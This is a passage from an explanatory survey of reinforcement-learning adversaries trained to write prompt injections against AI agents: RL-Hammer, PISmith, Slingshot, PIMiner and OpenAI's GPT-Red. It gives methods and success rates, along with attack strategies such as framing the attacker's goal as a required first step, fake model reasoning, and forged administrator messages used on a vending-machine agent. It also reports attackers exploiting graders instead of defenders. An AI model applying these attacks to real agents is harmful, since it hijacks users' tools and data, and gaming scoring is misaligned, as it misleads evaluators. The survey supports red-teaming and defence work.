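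## Small language models trained to attack AI agents

A prompt injection usually takes one move, compared with hundreds in a game of Go. Most of the adversaries trained to write these injections are small language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. They can already write fluent text before this training, so they only have to learn which texts work as attacks.

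### Rewards within a group

The usual training algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each test case, which pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal, the adversary writes K different texts, and each earns a reward r of 1 if the attack works and 0 if it fails. The algorithm then calculates each text's *advantage*:

A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes texts with a positive advantage more likely and texts with a negative one less likely. A success has a larger advantage, and so more effect on training, when it is rare. If one of eight texts succeeds, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.33, so the success has an advantage of about 2.65 and each failure about −0.38. If four succeed, each success has an advantage of 1 and each failure −1.

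Proximal policy optimization, which was used to train the robot adversaries, needs a second network to predict the expected reward. Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, consider such a network unstable and resource-intensive to train for prompt injection. GRPO uses the group's mean reward instead.

The drawback is that a group in which every text gets the same reward teaches the adversary nothing, because all its advantages are zero. If each text has a chance s of success, the probability that a group contains both successes and failures is:

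P(mixed) = 1 − (1 − s)^K − s^K

The two subtracted terms are the probabilities that all K texts fail and that all K succeed. For groups of eight:

| Chance that one text succeeds | Groups with both results |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 7.7% |
| 5% | 34% |
| 20% | 83% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 95% | 34% |

When 0.1% of attempts succeed, the algorithm goes through about 125 groups, or 1,000 attempts, for each group it can learn from. Larger groups would help, but the group size K would have to be about 410 for 34% of groups to contain both successes and failures. This cold-start problem is worse against the most robust models, because an untrained adversary may fail every time.

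The formula applies to one test case. Over many cases, the average chance of a mixed group can be lower than the average success rate suggests. For example, if every text works in one case out of twenty and none works in the others, the adversary succeeds in 5% of its attempts, but no group contains both successes and failures.

In the aircraft tests, miss distance ranked the runs that did not end in a failure, and the margin did the same for driving. When an agent ignores an injection, there is no obvious measure of how close the injection came to working. *Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramer, 2026) uses a learned reward that scores candidate texts by comparison, so failed attempts can still receive different scores. The method is closer to searching for a single attack than to training a reusable adversary, because it trains on one pairing of user task and attacker goal at a time.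 Training stops when the attack works and the agent also completes the user's task, or when a query budget runs out.

### Learning from rare successes

Wen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the adversary. With plain GRPO, it reached a success rate of about 60% against an undefended model of the same size, but stayed near zero against models with defences. Training first on the undefended model and then on defended ones did not help, because the adversary had learned tricks that worked only on the undefended model. However, partway through training on the undefended model, some of the adversary's texts also happened to work on a stronger one.

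Their method, RL-Hammer, takes advantage of this by training against an easy and a robust target at the same time. The same text goes to both, and the reward is:

- 1 if it beats both targets
- α if it beats only the robust one
- 1 − α if it beats only the easy one
- 0 if it beats neither

The weight α lies between 0 and 1. The easy target produces mixed groups early in training. A text that also beats the robust target then earns a higher reward. Wen and colleagues also removed GRPO's usual penalty for drifting away from the original model. That penalty preserves a chatbot's general abilities, which an adversary does not need.

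Wen and colleagues tested RL-Hammer mainly on InjecAgent, a benchmark that gives the agent only two tools, the one the user needs and the one the attacker wants it to call. RL-Hammer succeeded in 98% of cases against GPT-4o and 72% against GPT-5, compared with at most 3% for the simpler attacks. Wen and colleagues write that its success rate was at least 80% against every target, but their results show 72% for GPT-5 and 77% for Claude 4 Sonnet.

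AgentDojo, a harder benchmark, has 97 user tasks and 629 injection test cases in four settings: office work, banking, travel and the messaging service Slack. The agent can use every tool in the setting, and an attack counts as successful only if it changes the environment as the attacker wanted, for example by sending the right amount to the right account. RL-Hammer's success rate was 51% against GPT-4o and 26% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some attacks failed because the agents couldn't complete the attacker's task, not because they resisted the attack. When Wen and colleagues gave the agents the attacker's goals as ordinary user requests, GPT-4o completed only 63% of them and Claude 3.5 Sonnet only 40%.

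The adversary made 40 passes through 310 training goals, with eight attempts at each goal per pass. It wrote about 99,000 texts in total, and each went to two targets. Wen and colleagues warn that a commercial provider might notice so many queries and block the account.

*PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) identified two ways GRPO wastes rare successes. The adversary tends to copy the few texts that worked, so its output becomes repetitive before it has found a generally effective approach. Failures also dominate each update when they far outnumber successes, although a failure gives little information about what would have worked.

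The PISmith method addresses each problem. It adds a bonus for varied output, which grows as the success rate falls. The bonus applies only when variety has dropped below a threshold, because a permanent bonus would push the model towards random words. PISmith also multiplies the advantage of a success by up to about five when successes are rare. In a group with one success in eight, the success's advantage of 2.65 without the multiplier balances the seven failures' combined −2.65. A multiplier of four raises the success's advantage to 10.6, so it outweighs the failures.

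Yin, Geng and colleagues measured how much each remedy contributed by using a 4-billion-parameter adversary to attack Meta-SecAlign-8B, an open model fine-tuned to ignore injected instructions. They trained the adversary on only 100 examples from one of 13 sets of question-answering, retrieval and long-document tasks, then averaged its results over all 13.

| Training method | Success rate per attempt |
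|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 5% |
| Larger advantages for rare successes | 9% |
| Bonus for variety | 57% |
| Both (PISmith) | 87% |
| RL-Hammer | 48% |

Keeping the output varied mattered more than multiplying the advantages, which added little on its own because an adversary that stops exploring has few successes to amplify.

RL-Hammer and PISmith both still depend on some attempts succeeding against the robust target. If every attempt in a group fails, every advantage is zero, and PISmith's multiplier leaves it at zero. RL-Hammer can learn from the easy target in the meantime, but this helps only if attacks that work on the easy target sometimes work on the robust one. Both methods ended with a 0% success rate against two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-5.6-Terra. OpenAI had reported success against frontier models with GPT-Red, an attacker trained alongside its defenders, but had not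 released it.

### Climbing from weaker to stronger targets

The KataGo adversary got past its cold start by first beating old, weak versions of the program. Yin and colleagues do the same with language models. They train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model as the adversary, using unmodified PISmith and the same training cases throughout. Only the frozen target changes between stages, and each stage continues training the adversary from the previous one.

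To choose the target for each new stage, they freeze the adversary and run it on the training cases against the candidate targets. They then train it against the most robust target that it beats at least occasionally, and repeat the process until they have trained it against the model they wanted to attack. If the adversary never beats any of the remaining candidates, the procedure stops without a result.

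The experiments use AgentDyn, a benchmark built on AgentDojo. It has 60 user tasks and 560 injection test cases across GitHub, daily life and shopping. Its tasks are longer and more open-ended than AgentDojo's. The agent also comes across harmless instructions that it should follow, so it can't protect itself by ignoring every instruction it reads. Training used only the GitHub cases.

| Training targets, in order | Tested on | ASR | ASR@10 |
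|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | Luna | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, Luna | Luna | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna | Luna | 66.3% | 87.5% |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna, Terra | Luna | 69.6% | 93.8% |
| Terra | Terra | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5-nano, Terra | Terra | 0.9% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna, Terra | Terra | 18.3% | 45.0% |

Training an adversary against a weaker target does not always prepare it for a stronger one. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-nano are both weaker targets than Luna, but only training against GPT-5-nano prepared the adversary for Luna. Training against GPT-5-nano did not prepare it for Terra unless it also trained against Luna in between.

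In the test before the Terra stage, the adversary trained only on GPT-5-nano failed in all 1,800 attempts on the training cases. Yin and colleagues point out that its true success rate may still be above zero. If the rate was the same for every attempt, it was probably below 0.17%. At 0.17%, about 1.3% of groups of eight attempts would be mixed, meaning they contain both successes and failures. After the Luna stage, 1.9% of attempts succeeded, and at least one of ten attempts succeeded in 6.1% of cases. At most about one group in sixteen could therefore have been mixed at the start of training, but the adversary still reached 45.0%.

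Yin and colleagues did not report the same measurement for the GPT-4o-mini adversary. They attribute its failure to Luna blocking almost everything it wrote, which is plausible but less directly supported. Their examples of what the adversaries wrote for one test case offer some support. The adversary trained on GPT-4o-mini told the agent, in capital letters, to cancel the user's task and do something else. The others kept the user's task and presented the attacker's goal as a step that had to come first. The text became calmer with each stage, and the Terra adversary wrote the shortest version, in which the unwanted action appears as an ordinary item in the user's own request. A robust model can easily recognise an instruction that contradicts the user. Such instructions worked on GPT-4o-mini, so training against it did not push the adversary to learn anything else.

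The overall results cover 560 cases, including the 180 GitHub cases on which the adversary trained. The Terra adversary broke 58.3% of those 180, so its ASR@10 on the other 380 was about 39%, which is a better estimate of how it would do on new tasks than the overall rate.

### Successes concentrated in some cases

Against Terra, the ASR@10 was 45.0%, far below the 87% or so expected if successes were spread evenly across cases. The adversary succeeded in 18.3% of all attempts, but in about 41% of attempts on the cases it broke at least once (18.3% divided by 45.0%).

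This affects how many attempts a tester should make. If each attempt had a 41% chance of success on some cases and no chance on the rest, ten attempts per case would find 99.5% of the breakable cases, and further attempts would find almost no more. Real cases surely vary more than that, but successes were also concentrated in a small share of cases against GPT-5.6-Sol, the most robust model in the family. The Terra adversary broke 5.7% of the cases in five attempts and 7.3% in ten. With its success rate of 2.9% per attempt, it would have broken about 25% in ten attempts if every case had been equally easy to break.

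An agent's incompetence is unlikely to be the main cause of this concentration, although the ordinary-request check on AgentDojo suggests it could produce the same pattern. Luna carried out the attacker's goal at least once in 93.8% of the same cases, so most of the goals are achievable with the tools provided, and Terra's resistance must vary from case to case. When Yin and colleagues raised Terra's reasoning effort from low to high, ASR@10 fell only from 48.4% to 43.6%.

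### Targets that played no part in training

The Terra adversary also successfully attacked all six models that Yin and colleagues had kept out of its training. The six come from several developers, and one, Qwen3.6-27B-SecOPD, has a defence designed against adaptive prompt injection. Yin and colleagues could not afford to train the adversary against a seventh target, Sol, but Sol belongs to the same family as two of the training targets.

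| Target | GitHub | Daily life | Shopping | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 94.4% | 97.0% | 94.4% | 95.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B-SecOPD | 80.0% | 97.5% | 82.8% | 87.1% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 80.0% | 47.0% | 15.0% | 47.3% |
| Muse-Spark-1.2 | 46.7% | 35.5% | 25.0% | 35.5% |
| GLM-5.3-flash | 43.9% | 20.5% | 2.8% | 22.3% |
| Gemini-3.6-flash | 25.6% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 21.8% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 16.7% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 7.3% |

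*All figures are ASR@10.*

The adversary did about as well on the newer GPT-6-Luna as on Terra, the last model it was trained against. But on some models, its success depended heavily on the domain. On GPT-6-Luna, it broke 80% of the GitHub cases but only 15% of the shopping cases, which were also new to it. Testing only on GitHub would therefore make that model look much more vulnerable than testing only on shopping.

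Yin and colleagues also ran one standard fixed attack against the six models, and it mostly scored zero. They did not test a template taken from the adversary's own output. Wen and colleagues noticed that RL-Hammer often settles on one opening and closing that it puts around any goal, so a tester could reuse that text without the model. The Terra adversary rewrites the user's request for each case, so its attacks are harder to reduce to a template, but one with blanks for the task and the goal might still achieve much of its success. Running such a template against the same six models would show how much the trained model adds.

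A team with a new target can also continue training an existing adversary against it. The Terra adversary began with an ASR@10 of 35.5% against Meta's Muse-Spark-1.2, so training did not have to start from zero successes. After further training against that model on the GitHub cases, it reached 82.3% on the full benchmark. Yin and colleagues then froze the adversary and ran it against the next version, Muse-Spark-1.3, which Meta had reported to be more resistant to prompt injection. It succeeded on 73.9% of cases, compared with 22.0% for the Terra adversary without the extra training.

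This experiment tested an adversary trained on one version of a system against its successor, which the cruise-control work did not do. Meta's update reduced the success rate from 61.9% to 45.4% per attempt but left most of the old weaknesses in place. Old adversaries rarely beat KataGo versions that had trained specifically against them. Meta's update was presumably not a response to this adversary, which may be why the adversary kept working.

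The adversaries also worked on AgentDojo without being trained on it. The one trained up to Luna had an ASR@10 of 72.5% against Luna, and the one trained up to Terra had 29.9% against Terra. The Terra results ranged from 17.7% on office tasks to 91.4% on Slack tasks. Because AgentDyn extends AgentDojo, success on both is weaker evidence that the attacks would work on real email accounts than success on two unrelated benchmarks would be.

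### An adversary that talks to the agent

In *David vs. Goliath*, Nellessen and Kachman (2026) study Slingshot, an adversary that attacks an agent by talking to it directly. Slingshot has no tools, while the agent can read bank records, send messages and change files. Slingshot tries to get the agent to use these tools in ways that it would normally refuse. It sees only the agent's replies and shortened tool outputs. Unlike in prompt injection, the environment contains no hostile text for the agent to read, so any failure comes from the conversation.

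The researchers trained a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters against an agent based on a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family. They call this a "cold start" because training began without example attacks. They took several steps to avoid the different kind of cold start described above. They chose 70 training tasks on which the untrained model already succeeded in 6% to 20% of attempts. At those rates, between 39% and 83% of groups of eight attempts would include both successes and failures. Half of the training runs used an easier version of the agent, which was not instructed to be vigilant about security. Another language model gave partial reward for a coherent strategy even when the attack failed. Without this partial reward, the success rate on the test tasks fell from 67.0% to 58.5%.

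The untrained model, instructed to act as an attacker, succeeded in 1.7% of attempts, compared with 67.0% for the trained model. Nellessen and Kachman chose the 41 test tasks because the untrained model succeeded in no more than 6% of attempts on each, so their selection ensured a low starting rate. The gain is still very large. With ten attempts per task, the trained model succeeded on 80.4% of tasks on average, only 13.4 percentage points more than with a single attempt, so here too the failures are concentrated in certain tasks.

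Slingshot learned to send one short message that reads like a technical command and leaves no room for discussion. The researchers had expected it to learn persuasion over several messages, and had allowed it three. The conversational setting mattered less than the wording. A version that could send only one message peaked at a success rate of 73.1% in training, compared with 77.4% for the version with three.

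Transfer to other agents was uneven:

| Model behind the agent | Untrained, plain instructions | Untrained, attack instructions | Slingshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B (training target) | 0.5% | 1.7% | 67.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 26.1% | 9.5% | 57.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.7% | 28.3% | 56.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.4% | 3.3% | 14.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.4% | 0.6% | 11.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | – | 3.3% | 1.0% |
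| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 2.6% | 0.3% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.0% |

Slingshot's 56.0% success rate on Gemini was only 15.3 percentage points above the 40.7% that an untrained model achieved by simply asking. The test tasks were hard for the Qwen agent but not necessarily for other agents. On the last three models, Slingshot did worse than the untrained model with attack instructions, and GPT-5 Nano and Claude 3 Haiku refused at least 99% of its attempts. Training against a single target had taught it a style that those models reliably reject.

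The adversary trained by Yin and colleagues transferred more widely, perhaps because it had trained against a series of targets ending with a very robust one. This is only a guess, since the two experiments differ in their targets, tasks and threat models. Wen and colleagues also found that transfer can be very narrow when the training target is a single robust model. An RL-Hammer adversary trained on GPT-5-mini, alongside the easy model, broke GPT-5-mini in 92% of cases and the closely related GPT-5 in none.

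### Search without weight updates

A tester can also have the adversary search for an attack in each case without updating its weights. Older search methods show a language model the agent's response to each failed attack and ask for a better attack. On InjecAgent, two of these methods, TAP and PAIR, succeeded against GPT-5-nano in 8% and 1% of cases, respectively, whereas PISmith's trained adversary succeeded in 95% of single attempts.

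Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Against Agent*, attribute the gap to a lack of memory, because these methods start afresh with every case. Their system, PIMiner, first builds a library of strategies by attacking four models. After each set of cases, a language model sorts the results into strategies and describes where each one works and where it fails. The system stores what it learns in readable text files instead of model weights. For a new case, PIMiner picks up to three strategies and makes up to ten attempts, revising the text after each failure. It also uses what it has just learned from other cases on the same target.

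On InjecAgent, PIMiner and PISmith both reached an ASR@10 of 100% on three OpenAI models. The results on AgentDojo were mixed:

| Target | PISmith, trained adversary | PIMiner, search with notes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 78% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 81% | 63% |
| GPT-5-nano | 38% | 53% |

These figures don't show which approach is better. Wang, Yin and colleagues took PISmith's results from the PISmith paper and ran PIMiner on only 30 AgentDojo cases, so 53% means 16 successes, and the true rate could plausibly be from about 35% to 70%. PIMiner used Claude Opus 4.7, a frontier model, while PISmith's adversary has 4 billion parameters. Both get ten attempts, but PIMiner sees the result of each attempt before making the next, while PISmith's adversary writes ten texts without learning whether any worked. PISmith's 38% on GPT-5-nano also rose to 75% once its training included cases from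 AgentDyn, so the lower figure reflects narrow training data.

Search is cheaper to set up than a trained adversary. Wang, Yin and colleagues report spending about $20 on queries to the target models while building the library. They estimate that reinforcement learning might need around 10,000 queries, which would cost more than $100 against a model like GPT-5. The $20 excludes the cost of the attacking frontier model, which they ran on an existing subscription. A trained adversary costs more at the start but can then write each new attack with one pass through a small model, so it suits repeated tests on many cases.

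The library also helped another attacker. When Wang, Yin and colleagues gave it to PAIR, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the attacking model, success against GPT-4o-mini rose from 14% to 52% on 21 cases. Strong targets were still hard to break. PIMiner succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in one of 30 AgentDojo cases and one of 21 cases from the public contest described earlier. These low rates reflect the limits of the search as much as the model's robustness.

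### Defences tested on fixed attacks

Developers who report that a defence stops nearly all attacks have often tested it on a published list of attack texts. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested whether such results hold by attacking twelve published defences, some against prompt injection and some against jailbreaks, in which users try to make a model break its rules. For each defence they chose the kind of attack that seemed most likely to work: reinforcement learning with GRPO, automated search, gradient-based optimisation or human attackers. Developers had originally reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but these adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

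Two of the defences change only the prompt. Spotlighting marks the outside material, for example with special delimiters, so the model can tell it apart from its instructions. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after that material. Nasr and colleagues measured success rates as low as 1% with AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but their search raised the rate above 95% for both defences. A contest with over 500 participants also produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching.

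One successful attack on Prompt Sandwiching presented the attacker's goal as something the agent had to do before it could help the user. The adversary trained by Yin and colleagues learned the same approach. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request, which offers little protection when the attacker's goal is presented as a step toward fulfilling that request.

Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker a large amount of computation because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much computation that would take. They used different attacks and benchmarks for different defences, so their success rates can't be used to rank the defences. A defence that forces attackers to use ten times as much computation may still be useful, and this kind of test would not show that.

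Some developers have since begun to test their defences with trained adversaries. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 defence paper, includes a test case in which a Llama model resisted the benchmark's fixed attack both with and without the new defence. The paper reports that after 20 rounds of training, RL-Hammer beat the undefended model but not the defended one. This is a more demanding test than the fixed attack, although it is a single case. But RL-Hammer also scored zero against GPT-5.6-Terra, which a better-prepared adversary broke in 45% of cases. Before crediting the defence, developers should check whether the adversary ever received a reward from the defended model during training.

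## GPT-Red: an attacker trained alongside its defenders

The adversaries described so far all trained against fixed systems. GPT-Red, a language model that OpenAI built to write prompt injections, trained against opponents that were learning to resist it. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes this as self-play. OpenAI uses the finished adversary to look for failures in its models before release. It also used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, a model family that includes Luna, Terra and Sol.

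GPT-Red began as a copy of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, so it was far better at writing and programming from the start than a 4-billion-parameter adversary. Its training used about as much computation as the reinforcement-learning stage of OpenAI's recent production models. Wallace and colleagues call it the largest published training run of its kind for safety.

GPT-Red learned to write jailbreaks and two kinds of prompt injection. An *indirect* injection, the kind discussed so far, reaches the agent through outside material. In a *direct* injection, the user tries to override the application developer's instructions, which rank above the user's own. GPT-Red had less training on jailbreaks, attacks with images and attacks spread over several messages.

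### One round of training

Each round starts from an ordinary task that a defender is in the middle of, such as finding a document among a user's files. The training program picks the defender, a point where outside material enters the task, and a goal for the adversary, for example to make the defender send a secret key to a web address. The round then goes as follows:

1. GPT-Red receives the goal, usually with the user's latest message and the original text of the search result, email or file that it may edit.
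2. It tries out drafts on the defender and submits one final attack. The program discards the trial runs.
3. The program checks the final attack against the rules of the environment. If the attack breaks a rule, GPT-Red's reward is 0.
4. If the attack is valid, the program inserts it and lets the defender continue from there.
5. GPT-Red earns a reward if the defender does what the attacker wanted. The defender earns one if it resists the attack and finishes the user's task.
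6. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

With every reward simplified to 0 or 1, an indirect injection can end in these ways:

| What the defender does | GPT-Red's reward | Defender's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Finishes the user's task and ignores the injection | 0 | 1 |
| Carries out the attacker's goal | 1 | 0 |
| Ignores the injection but doesn't finish the task | 0 | 0 |

The condition in the last row keeps the defender useful. A model could resist every injection in an email by refusing to open emails, but it would get no reward.

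For direct injections, GPT-Red and the defender often receive exactly opposite rewards, because the program checks only whether the defender followed its developer's instructions. For jailbreaks, the program scores how close the defender's answer comes to the most harmful answer possible. GPT-Red is trained to raise this score and the defender to lower it, so a partly successful jailbreak still earns GPT-Red some reward.

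### Trying out drafts

The small adversaries trained with RL-Hammer and PISmith write each attack in one pass, but GPT-Red can revise its drafts. It has a terminal for writing files and running code, and a tool that sends a draft to the defender. The tool returns a record of what the defender did and comments from language models acting as judges. It often also returns the likelihood the defender assigned to each piece of text. A rise in the likelihood of the intended action could indicate that a failed draft was close to working, much as miss distance did in the aircraft tests.

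In one published run, the defender had to report the first car brand in a message, and GPT-Red had to make it report a different one. GPT-Red wrote a script that tested five versions of an attack five times each. Four versions worked every time and the fifth worked once. GPT-Red then submitted one of the four reliable versions. Repeated testing guards against submitting attacks that work once and then fail, as contestants' attacks often did when Dziemian and colleagues replayed them on the same model.

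Wallace and colleagues measured how much the tool helps an adversary, using a model they had not trained to attack. One version of the adversary made N independent attempts to get a defender to break its developer's instructions, while the other sent N drafts in sequence, revising each one after seeing the result. The revising version succeeded in more cases, and its lead grew as N increased.

GPT-Red's success rates depend partly on this access, which many real attackers lack. Yin and colleagues let their adversary query the target but not see its likelihoods, and a stranger emailing somebody's assistant would normally see neither the likelihoods nor the record of what the assistant did.

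### Everyday tasks as attack environments

OpenAI already had large collections of tasks for training its models to browse, write code and use third-party software. Wallace and colleagues turned these into attack environments by interrupting a task when the defender reads outside material and letting GPT-Red edit a marked part of that material. GPT-Red may change the text of one website in a browsing task; the body of a message or the description of an event in an email or calendar task; and selected files in a coding task, before the defender reads them. The original tasks came with their own measures of success, which also show whether the defender did its job. OpenAI can therefore add attack environments as it adds ordinary training tasks.

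GPT-Red may edit only a single tool response or a small number of files that carry no special authority. It may not edit AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions for coding agents, or change how a tool works. Some environments also limit the attack's length or require it to follow the tool's normal output format.

For attacks with images, GPT-Red must submit a finished picture, which it makes with OpenAI's image generator, and it may place the picture only where an outsider could, such as in a banner advertisement. If the picture replaces a document, it must keep the facts and figures that the user needs, because the defender could not complete the task without them. For jailbreaks, the conversation must resemble one that a real user might have. The program also rejects requests that already contain the harmful material and only ask the defender to rework it, for example by translating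 it.

Ordinary code and language models together check these rules. An invalid attack earns 0, the same as a valid attack that fails. Qin and colleagues gave their driving adversaries a large negative reward for breaking a rule. GPT-Red doesn't need this penalty if the checks catch every invalid attack, because cheating then earns nothing. But if the checks missed one invalid attack in twenty, and invalid attacks always worked once inserted, cheating would earn 0.05 on average, more than the 0.03 that valid attacks would earn against a defender that resists 97% of them. Wallace and colleagues inspected the checks and judged them highly effective, but give no error rate.

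Some successful attacks exploited the scoring rather than the defender. In one environment, the developer had banned symbols and pictograms, and the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese. The automatic grader counted the reply as a violation, although few people would call that a security failure. Wallace and colleagues describe such tricks as common. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report on the new models, describes revised environments whose grading is less ambiguous and harder to exploit.

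### Defenders that change

Self-play gives the attacker a steady supply of new opponents, but not the stable problem that a frozen opponent provides. The defender's policy changes with every update, so an attack that earns a reward now may earn nothing a few hundred updates later.

Wallace and colleagues saw this in smaller runs that used only direct injections. When GPT-Red's predecessor found a strategy, its success rate rose, then fell as the defender learned to resist, until the adversary found another strategy. Its attacks progressed from crude attempts to override earlier instructions to more elaborate ones late in training. Yin and colleagues had to choose a series of targets, each a little harder than the last. Self-play can produce such a series automatically, though nothing guarantees that the steps will be small enough. If a defender suddenly learned to block everything, the adversary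 would be back at a cold start.

An adversary that is always trained against the latest defender might lose its ability to beat earlier ones. To check for this, Wallace and colleagues saved both models at intervals and played the saved versions against one another. Later adversaries almost always did better than earlier ones against every version of the defender. Similarly, new adversaries trained against KataGo usually beat older versions of the program.

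### The case for self-play

Wallace and colleagues also trained the adversary against a defender that did not learn. They report that the resulting adversaries did better against that defender but worse against others, and were more likely to settle on one style of attack. This is the most important comparison in the argument for self-play over training against a fixed target, but they publish no figures for it, so readers cannot tell how large the difference was.

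In the published comparison, defenders trained against a learning adversary became more robust than defenders trained against a frozen language model prompted to attack, even when that model could use the tool to revise its attacks. This shows that training the adversary makes the defenders more robust, but it does not show that the adversary has to train against defenders that are also learning.

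Liu and colleagues, working outside OpenAI, had made a similar case for self-play a year earlier, in 2025. In their method, Self-RedTeam, a single language model takes turns writing harmful requests and answering them, while another model judges the answers. They report that its attacks were more varied than those of an attacker trained against a fixed defender, which agrees with OpenAI's unpublished result. They also prove that the defender will answer every request safely if the two sides reach an equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing its strategy alone, but real training is not guaranteed to reach one. Self-RedTeam deals with jailbreaks in conversation, so its defender has no tools to misuse and no user's task to finish. GPT-Red instead uses separate models for the two sides, with many defenders and a wide range of agent tasks.

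Using many defenders may matter as much as using defenders that learn. In early self-play runs with a single defender, the adversary often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Wallace and colleagues then trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine different frozen defenders. When they tried the attacks that had worked on each model against the other eight, many failed.

The adversary had therefore learned to attack different models in different ways. This is stronger evidence of adaptation than the results of Yin and colleagues, whose adversary might have relied on phrasings that work on many models. If GPT-Red had relied on such phrasings, its attacks would have transferred better among the nine models. Some of the failures to transfer may be due to chance, since an attack can also fail when repeated on the model it first broke. GPT-Red may also find a particular model's weakness by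 trying drafts on it instead of recognising the weakness from experience. It would still be useful for testing a new system if the tester can give it enough queries.

The nine defenders did not learn during this experiment, so self-play can't explain the variety. Facing several different defenders was apparently enough to produce it. Researchers who can query many commercial models but cannot train them could try the same approach.

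### The human contest

OpenAI tested whether GPT-Red could handle situations outside its training by recreating a contest that Dziemian and colleagues ran in late 2025. The contest lasted three weeks and had a $40,000 prize pool. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of the attempts succeeded. The 41 scenarios involved assistants with tools, coding agents and agents that operate a computer through screenshots.

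In most scenarios, an attack had to pass two checks. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model scored the agent's final reply, mainly on whether it concealed what had happened. The second check excluded many attacks. When the agent took the harmful action, its reply passed about half the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro and about a quarter of the time for Claude Opus 4.5.

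Contestants could see an agent's response, revise their text and try again before asking for a judgement, much as GPT-Red does with its tool. A few skilled people had a large influence on the results. One template, which told the agent that it was inside a simulation, accounted for 63 successful attacks in 21 scenarios on nine models, all by the same person.

OpenAI removed the contestants' attacks and had language models write new ones against GPT-5.1, one of the contest's targets. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans with a single attempt and no access to the defender. It did much better with the query tool, and GPT-Red did better still with the same number of queries. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), the announcement accompanying the research, reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and the humans in 13%.

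The 13% may be the average success rate of human attacks, since Wallace and colleagues refer to an average success rate when they describe the same comparison. It cannot be the share of scenarios in which at least one contestant beat GPT-5.1, unless OpenAI's copy of the contest differs a good deal from the original. By the contest's own count, humans broke even the most resistant model, Claude Opus 4.5, in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%), and every other model, including GPT-5.1, in a larger share.

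The human success rate depends heavily on which attacks are counted. Across all the models, 3.2% of attempts succeeded, compared with 12.8% of the attacks that contestants submitted for judging. If the 84% counts scenarios that GPT-Red broke after many queries, and the 13% counts single human attacks, the comparison exaggerates GPT-Red's lead. The humans also had less time to attack GPT-5.1, which was included only in the second of the two main waves and received fewer attempts than any other model.

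GPT-Red is probably the better attacker in these scenarios, since 84% is a high rate by any of these counts. Wallace and colleagues caution that humans may still find new scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red does not consider. The contest organisers had already fixed the scenario, the place for the injection and the harmful action, so the experiment did not measure the ability to find these, which is a large part of a human tester's job.

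The contestants were already using one of GPT-Red's best strategies. It imitates the private reasoning a model writes before it answers, so that the model treats the attacker's instructions as its own earlier thoughts. OpenAI describes this as a new class of attack that an early version of GPT-Red discovered. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the contestants' attempts into 27 strategies, and fake reasoning had the highest success rate, at 4.3%. GPT-Red may well have found the strategy independently.

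### A coding agent and a vending machine

A second test used ten data-theft tasks that GPT-Red had not seen in training. The target was Codex, a coding agent, running on the small model GPT-5.4 mini. GPT-Red could attempt the tasks in any order, return to ones it had failed and apply what it learned from one to the next. For comparison, GPT-5.5 was given the same access, and each model had three runs. The two made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-Red went on to solve harder ones after GPT-5.5 got stuck. A capable general model apparently already has much of the skill needed for easy attacks, and the special training matters more as the target gets harder to break. Ten tasks are too few to estimate the difference precisely.

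The third target was a real vending machine in OpenAI's office, run by an AI agent from Andon Labs. The agent talks to customers on Slack, tracks stock, sets prices and orders products. GPT-Red received a description of the system and access to a simulation that closely resembled it, where GPT-Red could send messages and watch which tools the agent used. Its three goals were to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, to have the agent order something worth more than $100 and sell it for 50 cents, and to cancel another customer's order.

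After practising in the simulation, GPT-Red achieved all three on the real machine. Its messages contained forged data that made them appear to come from a trusted administrator. OpenAI reported the weaknesses and said new safeguards were being tested.

This is a small but unusually realistic case of a trained adversary's attacks working outside the environment where it developed them. An outsider would have had to build the simulation first, from less information. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) recommends a conventional remedy for the weakness, which is to have the application's own code check every tool call against the logged-in user's permissions. With such a check, a forged line of text could not give a customer administrator permissions, even if the model treated the text as genuine.

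### GPT-5.6 and the attacks it trained on

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from GPT-Red, then tested how well the new model resisted other attacks. It had already been using attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors, starting with GPT-5.2 according to Wallace and colleagues, or GPT-5.3 according to the announcement.

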